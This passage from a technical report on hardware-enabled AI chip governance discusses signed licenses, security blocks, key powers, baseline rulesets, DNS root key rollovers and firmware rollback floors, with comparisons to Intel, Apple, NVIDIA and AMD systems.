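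Nonces make licenses harder to stockpile, since nobody can sign a license until the chip has generated the nonce for it. An owner could still request licenses early and build up a large allowance on a chip that stays switched on, so the chip or the authority would need to cap the total.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2024 design has a single license check, so an attacker can unlock the chip by disabling it. His 2025 paper proposes building thousands of "security blocks" into each chip. Each block is a small circuit that checks its own licenses and controls a minor but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right according to the first bit of its address.

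A block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, which the chip and its owner pass to the authority. When a valid license comes back, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops permitting operations. Since a few broken parts are enough to spoil a computation, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

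Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors. He cites an ECDSA circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates and assumes four transistors per gate. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, and he estimates that they would take up about the same share of the chip's area.

Each nonce is 128 bits long. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use 3.65 trillion licenses. (Petrie's footnote gives 36 trillion, about ten times what his inputs imply.) Even after that many, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^26, so the blocks don't need to store past licenses.

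Petrie would wire the authority's public key into mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit's physical pattern. The chipmaker could not replace the key with a firmware release, as it could in the 2024 design, but nobody else could replace it either if the matching private key were stolen. To limit the damage from a theft, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

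Unlike the earlier license, this design does not let the authority verify which chip it is licensing. A random number does not identify the chip that produced it, and the blocks hold no secret that could prove their identity. An owner could therefore submit numbers from smuggled chips as though they came from registered ones, though he would still get no more licenses than the authority had approved for him.

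Petrie also sketches a block that combines a fixed ID with a counter in antifuses, in case the random number generator is faulty. This would take about 2,000 antifuse bits for daily licenses over five years, and would also identify the block. Other designs replace public keys with secrets shared with the authority, in case a quantum computer breaks ECDSA. Shared secrets are awkward when two parties divide the signing, because whoever programs them into the chip could keep a copy and use it to issue licenses, which a public key would not allow.

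So far this is only a design, and Petrie reports no test chip. He acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate a chip's physical layout and that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. An attacker might also find a way to compute using only circuits that no block controls, so he recommends auditing the layout.

### How many signatures a day

The number of signatures the authority must produce each day is the number of chips, times the number of separately licensed blocks on each, times the number of renewals a day. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two renewals a day would need 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With one license per chip every 30 days, the same chips would need about 33,000 signatures a day.

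The difference affects security as well as cost. An authority could sign 33,000 licenses in a daily batch on a machine that is never connected to a network. To sign 23,000 a second in response to fresh random numbers, it would have to keep its private key on always-connected machines and leave every signing decision to software. Quantum-resistant signatures would add to the load, since 2 billion ML-DSA-87 signatures a day would come to about 9 terabytes.

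A hash tree, which Petrie does not discuss, would cut the number of signatures from 2 billion a day to 2 million. The authority would hash a chip's 1,000 nonces together in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one digest remained, which it would sign. Each block would check that signature and the ten hashes linking its own nonce to the digest, which would make the blocks slightly larger.

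### How long a license should last

The table shows the workload for a million chips at different license lifetimes, assuming that no chip loses power.

| License lifetime | Signatures a day, one license per chip | Signatures a day, 1,000 blocks per chip | Renewals per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 million | 2 billion | 3,650 |
| 7 days | 143,000 | 143 million | 261 |
| 30 days | 33,000 | 33 million | 61 |
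| 90 days | 11,000 | 11 million | 20 |

Long licenses suit owners and reduce the authority's work. A chip's 100 spare fuse bits, if it has that many, would last five years only with the 30-day or 90-day licenses. Long licenses also keep chips running when communications fail, which is why Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that are valid for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

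The authority cannot recall a license, so a refusal to renew takes effect only when the current license expires. Petrie and Aarne describe the same problem with rule changes, which an operator can ignore until the next renewal. At 10^15 FLOP a second each, 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. With 30-day licenses, an owner could start and finish that run on licenses already issued. Thirty-day licenses would therefore need a separate limit on job size, whereas the authority could interrupt such a run by refusing to renew 7-day licenses.

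Chips with no network connection can still receive licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes delivering them on physical media, and Petrie suggests that owners could email the authority a list of chip IDs. With numbered licenses, the site has to send that list only once. Licenses can then enter through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, so nothing can leak out through it.

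Nonces require traffic in both directions. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes per renewal, which comes to a gigabyte for a site with 100,000 chips. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a guard could not tell whether a dishonest insider had hidden stolen files among them. Numbered licenses seem better for an isolated site, if the chips have enough secure memory to record them.

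### What a usage policy can express

Usage policies need far fewer signatures than licenses, because the authority could sign a single policy for all chips and leave it in place for months. To get chips to adopt a new policy, a license could require a minimum policy version, much as Petrie and Aarne's licenses require a minimum firmware version. Petrie and colleagues also suggest requiring a license only for particular actions, such as very large training runs, or for a single run that the authority has approved.

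Treaty rules would probably start with limits on computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, describes thresholds in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. A limit on FLOP per second mostly limits how many chips can work together. Belfield describes capping the bandwidth between chips, which would stop an owner from linking them into a cluster large enough for frontier training.

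Total FLOP is harder to check because chips pass results to one another. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a log of the FLOP behind its data, with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and attach the log to everything it sends. In condensed form, their method for handling incoming data is:

```
for chip, flop in incoming_log:
    log[chip] = max(log.get(chip, 0), flop)
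total = sum(log.values())
```

Suppose chip X performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip Y, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. X's log then lists 2,000 for X and 1,000 for Y, a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, X would add Y's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. A log covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes.

Data loaded from outside is the weak point, because a developer could stop at the limit, save the partly trained model and load it into a "new" job as ordinary input. Petrie and Aarne would delay large inputs unless an auditor vouches for them. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP this way would take at least 30 months. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

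A chip cannot establish its location by itself. In the method Belfield considers best developed, a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by extracting its private key and answering from somewhere closer to the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* questions whether current chips protect their keys well enough against physical attack.

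The kind of work a chip does is harder still to check. Petrie and Aarne hope to analyse a record of a job's operations to detect whether it involves training or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They estimate about four person-years for basic checks and ten or more for sophisticated ones. Software that classifies jobs by their general patterns will sometimes flag innocent work, and a government that openly defied the rules could adjust its workload until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but some agreements depend on all sides being able to inspect it.

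| Rule | What the chip can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total FLOP | Logs that chips pass to one another | Earlier results disguised as new input |
| Limit on cluster size | Network connections and bandwidth | Several smaller clusters sharing results slowly |
| Approximate location | Its reply time to a trusted server | Needs a connection and a well-protected key |
| No training, or only approved training | A record of its operations | Disguised workloads and false alarms |
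| No harmful use of the output | Nothing reliable | The harm happens outside the chip |

No chip can enforce the last rule, because the same matrix multiplications can help design a medicine or a poison. A chip could run a program that screens its output, but the program would have to predict how people will use the text or the molecule. Inspectors, auditors and courts can investigate the actual use, and the authority can refuse the next license based on what they find.

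### Signed permissions already in use

Commercial products already use similar licenses. Intel On Demand let customers activate features built into some Xeon server processors. According to Intel's technical documentation, each license contains a 64-bit license ID, the processor's ID, a list of features and a code showing whether the upgrade is permanent or metered. Apart from the feature list, these closely match the fields in Petrie's license.

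According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), a customer activates a feature by loading a certificate for the licensing key and then the license itself. The processor checks the license against the certificate, and the feature becomes fully active after a cold reboot. An authority could use a similar certificate to change its everyday signing key without changing the root key in the chip. Intel's meter counts how long each feature has been in use, in one-second units by default, and reports the totals. The documentation does not describe an allowance that runs down to zero and stops the processor.

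Intel appears to have abandoned On Demand. The company archived the project's code repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that customers objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought. On Demand shows that a mass-produced processor can check a license tied to its own ID, but it is weak evidence that such a check is secure, since few people had much reason to attack it.

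Apple's system is still in use and has stricter checks. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, a device that installs new system software sends Apple's server a hash of each part, a nonce and its unique chip ID. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs the hashes together with the ID. The device verifies the result at start-up, so an owner cannot copy an old version's approval from one device to another. Unlike Petrie's license, Apple's permission is tied to both the software and the chip. But the device needs a network connection for every update, and the permission covers only installation, with no limit on how long the software can run afterwards.

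| Design | What it permits | What the permission is tied to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024 | A number of clock cycles | Chip ID and license ID | Paper design |
| Petrie, 2025 | A number of operations in one block | Nonce | Paper design |
| Intel On Demand | Extra processor features, permanent or metered | Processor ID and license ID | Apparently abandoned |
| Apple | Installing one version of the software | Chip ID, software hashes and nonce | In use |

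Apple and Intel also each controlled the hardware that checked the permissions, so neither product tested a license from an independent signer.

Prototypes for AI chips are further behind. In April 2026, Ansari cited an assessment that rated on-chip mechanisms as having "low technological readiness" because no functional prototypes existed. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an AI chip's power consumption from outside the chip, which could help check a meter but does not involve a license.

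## Limits built into the hardware on what each key can order

A signature check shows who signed an order, but not which orders that party may give. A chipmaker could write such limits into the firmware, for example by letting the authority's key extend a chip's running time but not read the data on it, but the next firmware update could remove them. The second signature that arrangement C requires would protect the chipmaker and the authority from each other, but it would do little for the chip's owner, who may want protection from both.

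A lasting limit has to be in a part of the chip that no update can change. The boot ROM can hold a rule about who must sign firmware, but it runs only at start-up. Fuses can hold key hashes, counters and one-way switches, but something else has to control when the chip writes them. If ordinary firmware can write every fuse, one bad release could fill the spare key slots with worthless values, so the boot ROM should lock those slots before it starts the firmware. A separate circuit can enforce a limit for as long as the chip is running. The strongest limit is to build the chip without the connection that a forbidden action would need, because then no signature can enable that action.

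Petrie and Aarne similarly conclude that if the signers want to commit never to issue certain updates, the guarantee processor needs what they call "unmodifiable structure". They add that any such commitment leaves the system less able to enforce new rules later.

### Who should hold each power

No published design allocates every power over an AI chip. The table below is inferred from the flexHEG reports, Petrie's license and the boot sequences of Caliptra and OpenTitan, and it assumes arrangement C. The flexHEG reports offer the least guidance on debug access, the test connection engineers use to look inside a faulty chip.

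| Command | Who should hold the power | Where the limit sits | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load firmware | Chipmaker, with the authority's approval | Boot ROM, with both key hashes in fuses | The chipmaker alone could drop the license check; the authority alone could install spying code |
| Issue a license | Authority | Authority's key in ROM or fuses; a separate circuit or guarantee processor runs the check | The chipmaker would license its own customers |
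| Raise the version floor | Both | Boot ROM and fuses | Either party alone could strand chips without usable firmware |
| Disable temporarily | Authority, by not renewing a license | The circuit that meters the license | The chipmaker, or its government, could switch off foreign customers |
| Disable permanently | Nobody outside the chip | A tamper circuit with no remote input | Either party, or a thief with its key, could destroy a country's chips |
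| Open debug access | Both, for one named chip at a time | Boot ROM and fuses | The chipmaker could use it as a way round the authority |
| Read workload data | The owner, and anyone the owner chooses | Encryption keys that never leave the chip | Either party could copy models and customer data |
| Replace a key | Each party, for its own key only | Boot ROM, with spare key hashes in fuses | The chipmaker could put its own key in the authority's place |

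For firmware, the authority can hold up a repair but can't put its own code on anybody's chip.

Permanent disablement is the clearest case for a limit in hardware. In flexHEG, a tamper-detection system wipes the chip's secrets when somebody attacks the enclosure. It could also blow many tiny fuses on the AI chip so that it never works again. Petrie and colleagues keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Because no key can order permanent disablement, nobody can cause it by stealing or misusing a key. But nobody can call off a false alarm either, and a faulty sensor would ruin an expensive chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore list rare false positives among their design goals.

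Workload data is the hardest thing to protect with hardware limits, because the guarantee processor must see the data going into and out of the AI chip to check anything. Designers can't block that access by leaving out a wire. Petrie and colleagues want the processor to release only conclusions. For example, if three chips contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* FLOP to a result, their processors could combine their records and report only that the total was below some limit *L*. Encryption then keeps the underlying data from everyone except the intended recipient. But the code that decides what to release can be updated, so an update with enough signatures could make the processor release more. Owners would have to rely on the signature rules for that code and on outsiders reading each version.

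### Different approvals for different changes

Not every change deserves the same scrutiny. Petrie and Aarne's graded approval, which asks for fewer signatures when a setting stays within a fixed range, can also divide work between a chipmaker and an authority. A usage policy is in effect a file of settings that the authority signs, and a fixed range limits what it can put there:

```
def signers_needed(update):
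    both = {"chipmaker", "authority"}
    if update.changes_code:
        return both
    for name, value in update.settings.items():
        low, high = allowed_range[name]
        if not low <= value <= high:
            return both
    return {"authority"}
```

Suppose one setting is the largest job a chip will run without special approval, and its range is 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. The authority could lower the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 by itself, but lowering it to 10^24 would also need the chipmaker's signature.

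The table of ranges can stay in updatable code, because changing that code already requires both signatures. Only that requirement has to go in the boot ROM, which keeps the permanent part small. This arrangement does not protect an owner if the two signers act together. An owner worried about that would need the ranges themselves in ROM or fuses.

The width of the range determines how much power the smaller approval carries. If the authority could set the job limit to zero, it could in effect switch the chip off. Designers should therefore ask what a chip could still do with every setting at its most restrictive permitted value, since several mild restrictions can add up to a severe one.

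Lower thresholds can also undermine higher ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, describes a system in which every state or bloc with signing power must approve new firmware. Because each version expires, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current one. This prevents a single signer from shutting down everybody's chips by refusing to agree on the next version.

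If extending old firmware takes only one signature, one state could avoid a stricter version that all the signers had agreed on after new evidence of danger. It could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed.

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, each with a weakness. Requiring more signatures for an extension brings back the threat of a shutdown, because with three signers and a majority rule, any two could refuse and make demands of the third. Remote attestation would expose the old firmware, unless the state claimed that the chips had been lost in transit. Each signer's private key could be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

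### A minimum that nobody can revoke

In addition to graded approval, which limits who can tighten the rules, a baseline ruleset limits how strict the rules can become. If a chip's license or firmware expires, the chip falls back to a restricted mode instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie compare this mode to a bill of rights because it guarantees owners some computation whatever the signers decide.

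Petrie and colleagues describe two versions of such a limit. In one, a chip runs any workload if it can confirm that it belongs to a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside. The maximum cluster size would roughly match what a determined criminal could assemble anyway from unregulated chips. In the other, authorities sign particular workloads as safe, such as running one tested model with its safeguards in place, and every chip accepts those workloads forever.

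The second version could greatly reduce the number of licenses needed. If authorities approved most of the popular models, most chips that serve models to the public could run without a license, and owners would apply only for development work. If 800,000 chips out of a million ran that way, the authority would sign about 6,700 thirty-day licenses a day instead of 33,000.

Letting a key approve workloads also creates a dangerous new power, because a state that could approve its own workloads could exempt itself from the rules. Even an honest approval may turn out badly, since people sometimes discover what a model can do long after its release, and nobody could withdraw the signature.

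With a baseline, a state that lost a vote could fall back to it, so the state might accept a system in which it had no veto. Lifetime extensions would also matter less, because expiry would no longer stop a chip completely. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

Petrie and Aarne warn that a baseline set too high limits what the system can govern, while one set too low is almost the same as having none. At 10^15 FLOP a second per chip, performing 10^26 FLOP would take a cluster of 100 chips about 32 years, 1,000 chips about three years, and 10,000 chips less than four months. A baseline of 10,000 chips would therefore make a limit of 10^26 FLOP on training runs ineffective. A baseline of one chip would be useless to a company whose models don't fit in one chip's memory.

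The right baseline also changes over time. If better algorithms let developers train the same model with a tenth of the computation, 1,000 chips could do in under four months what used to take three years. An irrevocable baseline can't be lowered to account for this.

Petrie and Aarne call it a major downside that nobody could patch a security hole in the fallback version without the users' cooperation. Owners would install fixes for bugs that slowed their chips but would have little reason to close loopholes they were using, so the remaining bugs would be the ones that weakened governance. A mistake in the boot ROM would be worse, because even a willing owner would have to replace the chip to fix it.

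Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be technically very difficult in early versions of flexHEG, and suggest that designers could perhaps add it later. Chips already in use would need a place for it that later updates couldn't change, so it would probably have to wait for a later generation of hardware.

### One-way ratchets and rules about future rules

A ratchet is a rule that lets other rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet that allows rules to become only more permissive. They note that it needs hardly any mechanism, because owners who aren't forced to update will install only the versions that give them more options. Under this ratchet, owners would never have to worry that a future update would make their chips report to somebody.

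For the same reason, nobody could make owners patch a security flaw or accept a control that the first version lacked, such as licenses. The signers could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence. This kind of ratchet is also incompatible with licenses that require a minimum firmware version, because those licenses force updates.

Aarne and Petrie imagine that it could suit the period after a serious accident, when governments might agree that advanced AI is dangerous without knowing how dangerous. New chips could start with a ban on every workload above a moderate FLOP threshold, and the signers could add exceptions as they learned more. The first restricted chips would go to data centres that only run approved models, while most of the world's older chips would have no such restrictions. The weak point is again algorithmic progress, which could make computations below the original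 threshold dangerous.

Fuses could ensure that a single numerical limit moves in only one direction, though the flexHEG reports don't propose this. For example, the FLOP limit could be 10^(24 + *b*), where *b* is the number of blown fuses in a reserved row. Each blown fuse would raise the limit tenfold, and nobody could lower it again. The circuit could also be wired so that each blown fuse lowered the limit and nobody could raise it. This works for numbers because a chip can easily compare them, but it has no general way to check whether one program for classifying workloads is stricter than another.

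States might want a guarantee that no later ruleset will favour or harm a particular country, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could express this precisely enough for a chip to check. A ruleset could slow down one type of chip or AI model without naming any country, and still mainly hurt the state that uses that type. Hardware can enforce simpler rules, such as which parties must sign, how much a number can change, or that a usage policy must not single out chips by ID. Even with the ban on chip IDs, the authority could still discriminate through licenses, which name individual chips.

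Petrie and colleagues also describe a temporary alternative, the binding commitment. An owner commits chips to a ruleset that no one, including the owner, can remove for a fixed period. Other parties can verify the commitment and make matching ones. The time limit reduces the harm from a badly written rule, because the rule eventually expires. To avoid a gap, the parties could agree to renew well before the commitments expire, so that a refusal would give the others some warning.

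### Replacing and revoking keys

The power to replace signing keys also needs limits, because whoever can replace a key gains all its powers. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, the signers' public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. This determines the first signers, but keys may need replacing during a chip's life if they are stolen, lost or outdated.

One way to replace stolen keys is to install spares at the factory, as Caliptra does with its vendor's list of revocable keys. With four keys on the list, a signer could have three stolen and revoked and still have one to use. Revoking the last key would leave the chip unable to accept anything new from that signer.

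Another way to replace signing keys is to certify an everyday key with the root key, as Intel On Demand did for its licenses. The root key can then stay in a vault, and issuing a new everyday key uses up none of the spares. A third method, in which the old key signs its own successor, works for planned changes but fails after a theft, because the thief can also sign a successor.

The power to revoke keys needs as much care as the power to replace them. If the chipmaker could revoke the authority's last key under arrangement C, a boot ROM that still required the authority's signature would never accept new firmware again, while one that skipped the missing signature would end the authority's veto. A safer rule would let each key revoke only itself. A thief who used a stolen key this way would only disable it, and the next key on the list would take over. A lost key is less urgent than a stolen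 one because nobody can misuse it, but the chip must already have a record of which key comes next.

Revocation also has to reach the chip, and an owner who benefits from a stolen key won't deliver the message that cancels it. If a thief has the chipmaker's key, the authority can require the owner to install the revocation before it renews a license. But if a thief has the authority's license key, the thief can supply licenses indefinitely, and the owner no longer needs the authority. The best protection is an everyday license key whose certificate expires. A thief's licenses would then stop working within a few months, provided the root key was still safe. A chip without a trustworthy clock could enforce the expiry by counting cycles since it first accepted each certificate.

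### Two organisations and the internet's root keys

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) has for years used a similar system of long-lived and short-lived keys held by different organisations. DNS turns names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for .org, .com and every other ending. Digital signatures protect the root zone because a forged entry could misdirect traffic for a whole ending.

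ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, controls the key signing key (KSK). Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone's contents with a zone signing key (ZSK). BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test* describes ICANN and its affiliate running the KSK ceremonies and Verisign maintaining the root zone. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store the public half of the KSK, much as a chip stores a root key.

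According to *Root KSK Ceremonies*, published by IANA, the ICANN-run office that manages the DNS root, ceremonies usually take place four times a year and include outsiders called Trusted Community Representatives. Typically, ICANN's key-signing key (KSK) signs a set of Verisign's zone-signing keys (ZSKs) for a three-month period. The August 2026 ceremony, for example, covered the last quarter of the year. Verisign's signing power therefore expires unless ICANN renews it, rather like a chip's license.

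The two signing powers in the DNS root are not fully separate. Verisign can't appoint a new key-signing key (KSK), but the KSK holder could create its own zone-signing key, sign it, and use it to sign false entries that resolvers would accept. It would still have to get those entries to the resolvers, since Verisign maintains the real zone. The main safeguards are the key ceremonies and the practical division of work. If a chip copied this hierarchy, with the chipmaker's root key certifying the authority's key, the chipmaker could appoint itself as the authority. To have an independent veto, each party needs its own key hash in the chip's fuses.

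The DNS root also provides a recent test of replacing a key that millions of machines rely on. According to slides from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the current KSK first signs a set of keys that includes the new one. Later the new KSK takes over the signing, while the old one stays in the set. The old KSK is then marked as revoked, so that resolvers stop trusting it, and is finally removed. ICANN explains that resolvers using the automatic process must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. This delay gives the real owner a chance to notice a key that a thief has added.

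| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | ICANN generates the new key, KSK-2024 |
| 11 January 2025 | KSK-2024 appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 replaces KSK-2017 as the signing key |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of KSK-2017 |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of KSK-2017 |

The October change took place as planned at 14:00 UTC on the 11th, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. On 15 October, ICANN said it had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them.

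This was the second change of the root KSK. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) reports that the first was due in October 2017, but ICANN postponed it by a year after seeing confusing signals from the root servers. ICANN planned to change the key every three years after that, but the second change came eight years after the first. The pandemic interrupted the ceremonies. ICANN also abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the hardware holding it had reached the end of its life, according to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. An authority for AI chips would face similar delays, since its signing machines would wear out while the chips were still in use.

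Unlike a resolver, a chip also couldn't recover from a missed key change if its fuses didn't include the new key. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, software vendors often deliver new root keys through their ordinary updates, and IANA offers a tool for fetching them, so a resolver that misses a change can get the key later. Before the October change, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers sending data had adopted KSK-2024. If 5% of a million chips missed a similar change, 50,000 couldn't accept new firmware or licenses, which is a good reason to install the replacement keys at the factory.

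## Minimum firmware versions when two parties sign

Suppose the chipmaker and the authority both sign firmware version 12, and a researcher then finds a flaw in it that lets owners evade a limit on large training runs. The two organisations sign version 13, which fixes the flaw, but their signatures on version 12 remain valid, so an owner who kept a copy can reinstall it.

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, calls installing an older firmware version to get around newer protections a downgrade or roll-back attack. On a chip that needs licenses, the most useful version to an attacker would be the last one from before licensing began because, as Petrie points out, it has a genuine signature and no license check.

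A chip's boot ROM rejects firmware below the minimum version, but only once that minimum has been raised on that chip. Petrie proposes raising it at the factory on new chips and asking owners of existing chips to raise it when they first install the licensing firmware. An owner who ignored the request could keep running the old firmware indefinitely.

### Storing a number that can only rise

A blown fuse can't be reset, so a minimum version stored in fuses can rise but never fall. This rules out ordinary binary counting, because going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100, which would require resetting two fuses. Minimums that rise after sale instead use one fuse per step, so a minimum of 12 is stored as 12 blown fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* gives Caliptra's main firmware 128 fuses for this purpose. Jetson, NVIDIA's line of small embedded computers,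 also allows 128 increases, according to NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*. Those 128 increases last more than ten years at one a month, or about two and a half years at one a week.

Protecting against faulty fuses requires more fuses. CHIPS Alliance recommends three for each step up in the minimum version, and counts the step as taken if any of the three has blown, because a fuse is far more likely to fail to blow than to blow by itself. Its example configuration leaves each of the chip's other components only eight steps.

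When its 128 steps run out, a Caliptra chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum version, but nobody can block any later release. *SE Anti-Rollback OTP Bit Consumption*, from Silicon Labs, which makes small wireless chips, says that any update that needs to raise the minimum fails once the steps run out. Its example device has 65,535 rollback bits, so Caliptra's 128 steps are a design choice rather than a physical limit.

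One row of fuses can also protect many minimum versions. A Jetson has too few fuses to store a minimum version for each of its later software components, so NVIDIA lists those minimums in a configuration file and uses the fuses to stop owners from restoring an old copy of the file. The chipmaker and the authority could both sign such a file, with one minimum version for the AI chip's firmware and another for usage policies. Each revision of the file would use up one step in the fuses, however many minimums it changed.

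### Who may raise the floor

Raising the minimum firmware version to 13 gives a party much more power than withholding its signature from version 13, because it stops the chip from starting with version 12 at the next restart. If the party only withholds its signature, the chip can't run version 13 but can go on restarting with version 12.

If only the chipmaker could raise the minimum version under arrangement C, it could sign version 13 and make it the minimum. The authority would then have to either countersign code it had not finished reading or let chips stop. Under arrangement B, where firmware needs no countersignature, the chips would move to a version the authority had never approved. If only the authority could raise the minimum, it could set it to 14 when the chipmaker had written nothing after 13. This could happen through a clerical error, and nobody could lower the minimum afterwards.

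#### One floor that rises only with jointly signed firmware

Caliptra's rules solve most of this problem. Only boot ROM code may blow the fuses that record the minimum firmware version. It does so before any updatable firmware starts, and it acts only on signed files. If a file names a minimum version separately from its own version, the minimum cannot be higher than the file's own version. The jointly signed manifest that CHIPS Alliance specifies for the rest of the chip's firmware also has a single version number.

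If the authority took the owner's place, neither party could raise the minimum firmware version alone. They also could not jointly set it to a version that did not exist, because a chip accepts a minimum of 13 only if it already holds a release numbered 13 or higher that both have signed.

This rule does not help if version 13 raises the floor and then turns out not to work. CHIPS Alliance warns that nobody can undo a mistaken increase, and that the only fix is a newer release at or above the new floor. That release would need two signatures.

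Owners of phones made by the Chinese company OnePlus ran into a similar problem in January 2026. According to Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026), OnePlus had added hardware rollback protection to several updates, and installing one of them blocked older software and most repair methods. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* reported that the protection relied on a fuse, and that phones stopped working when owners installed an earlier version.

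According to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), OnePlus said eight days after the first report that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next routine update. Until then, customers who wanted an older version had to contact its after-sales service. If the block relies on fuses, OnePlus cannot reset them, but it could reissue the old software with a version number above the new minimum. OnePlus could do that alone, while a chipmaker under arrangement C would also need the authority's signature.

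#### A floor for each signer

Some products already store separate limits for two parties. The Stratix 10, an Intel chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure, has one set of fuses for cancelling Intel's signatures and another for cancelling the owner's. For some of its products, NVIDIA adds a number stored in its own fuses to one stored in fuses that belong to the manufacturer of the finished device. If NVIDIA's number is 3 and the manufacturer's is 2, the minimum firmware version is 5. NVIDIA sets its number on the production line, and software cannot change it afterwards.

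Adding the numbers works there because NVIDIA has finished raising its share before the sale. If a chipmaker and an authority were both still active, either could raise the total alone. Intel's approach has the same problem under arrangement C. Version 12 needs both parties' approval, so either party could block it alone by cancelling its own approval. This would be useful if the authority had countersigned by mistake.

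A chip could instead enforce the lower of the two floors. If the chipmaker set 13 and the authority left its own at 12, version 12 would keep working until the authority raised its floor too. This gives the same protection as a joint floor but uses twice as many fuses.

#### A trial period before the floor rises

AMD lets a data centre operator install a firmware version without committing to it. The firmware runs on a security processor and provides SEV-SNP, a feature that protects customers' virtual machines from the data centre's own software. In an example in AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the operator's software installs version 1.51.21 on a machine committed to 1.51.1. While the new version is provisional, the only other version the machine will accept is 1.51.1. The operator can return to 1.51.1 or issue a commit command that makes 1.51.21 the new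 baseline. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, confirms that the command prevents a return to the earlier version.

A trial period would have saved a chip whose version 13 didn't work, but the old flaw can still be exploited until the trial ends. AMD lets the operator decide whether to commit, and an operator under an oversight regime might prefer never to do so. A governed chip would have to commit automatically after a fixed time, or the authority would have to refuse licenses to chips that had not committed.

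Jetson gives owners even more control, because its minimum firmware version cannot rise until somebody blows an opt-in fuse. According to an older NVIDIA bootloader guide, the start-up code checks the supply voltage and temperature before it blows a fuse, and tries again at the next start if conditions are unsuitable. An owner who controlled the power supply might be able to keep conditions unsuitable forever.

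### Minimum versions inside licenses

None of these arrangements makes an owner install version 13, and a chip that never receives it keeps its old minimum version. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if chips only have to report which rules they follow. To enforce new rules, they rely on the minimum version in each license, so an owner can ignore an update only until the current license runs out.

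Suppose the authority starts requiring version 13 on day *D*, each license lasts *L* days, and an owner may hold *s* spare licenses. The last chip must then move by day

*D* + *L* × (1 + *s*)

With *D* = 0, 30-day licenses and no spares, that is day 30. Ten days' notice would make it day 40, and one spare license would make it day 60. The formula assumes that licenses expire on fixed dates. Petrie's clock-cycle licenses have no such deadline, because an owner can save one and use it to run version 12 much later.

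Setting a minimum version in a license gives the authority no new power, since it can already refuse to renew for any reason. Mistakes are also easier to correct. If the authority required version 14 by accident, chips would stop computing as their licenses expired, but they would still start, and a corrected license would let them compute again.

License minimums also handle disagreement between the signers better than flexHEG's expiring firmware does. Aarne and Petrie's main worry about expiring firmware is that a signer could bypass the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign anything, which would shut down everyone else's chips. With license minimums, the authority could keep accepting version 12 while it argued with the chipmaker about version 13, though this would leave a known flaw in use.

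Version 12 itself checks the license, so if its flaw is in that check, the owner can run it without a license and the deadline has no effect. A separate guarantee processor would still enforce the deadline, unless the flaw was in its own firmware.

### From version 12 to version 13, day by day

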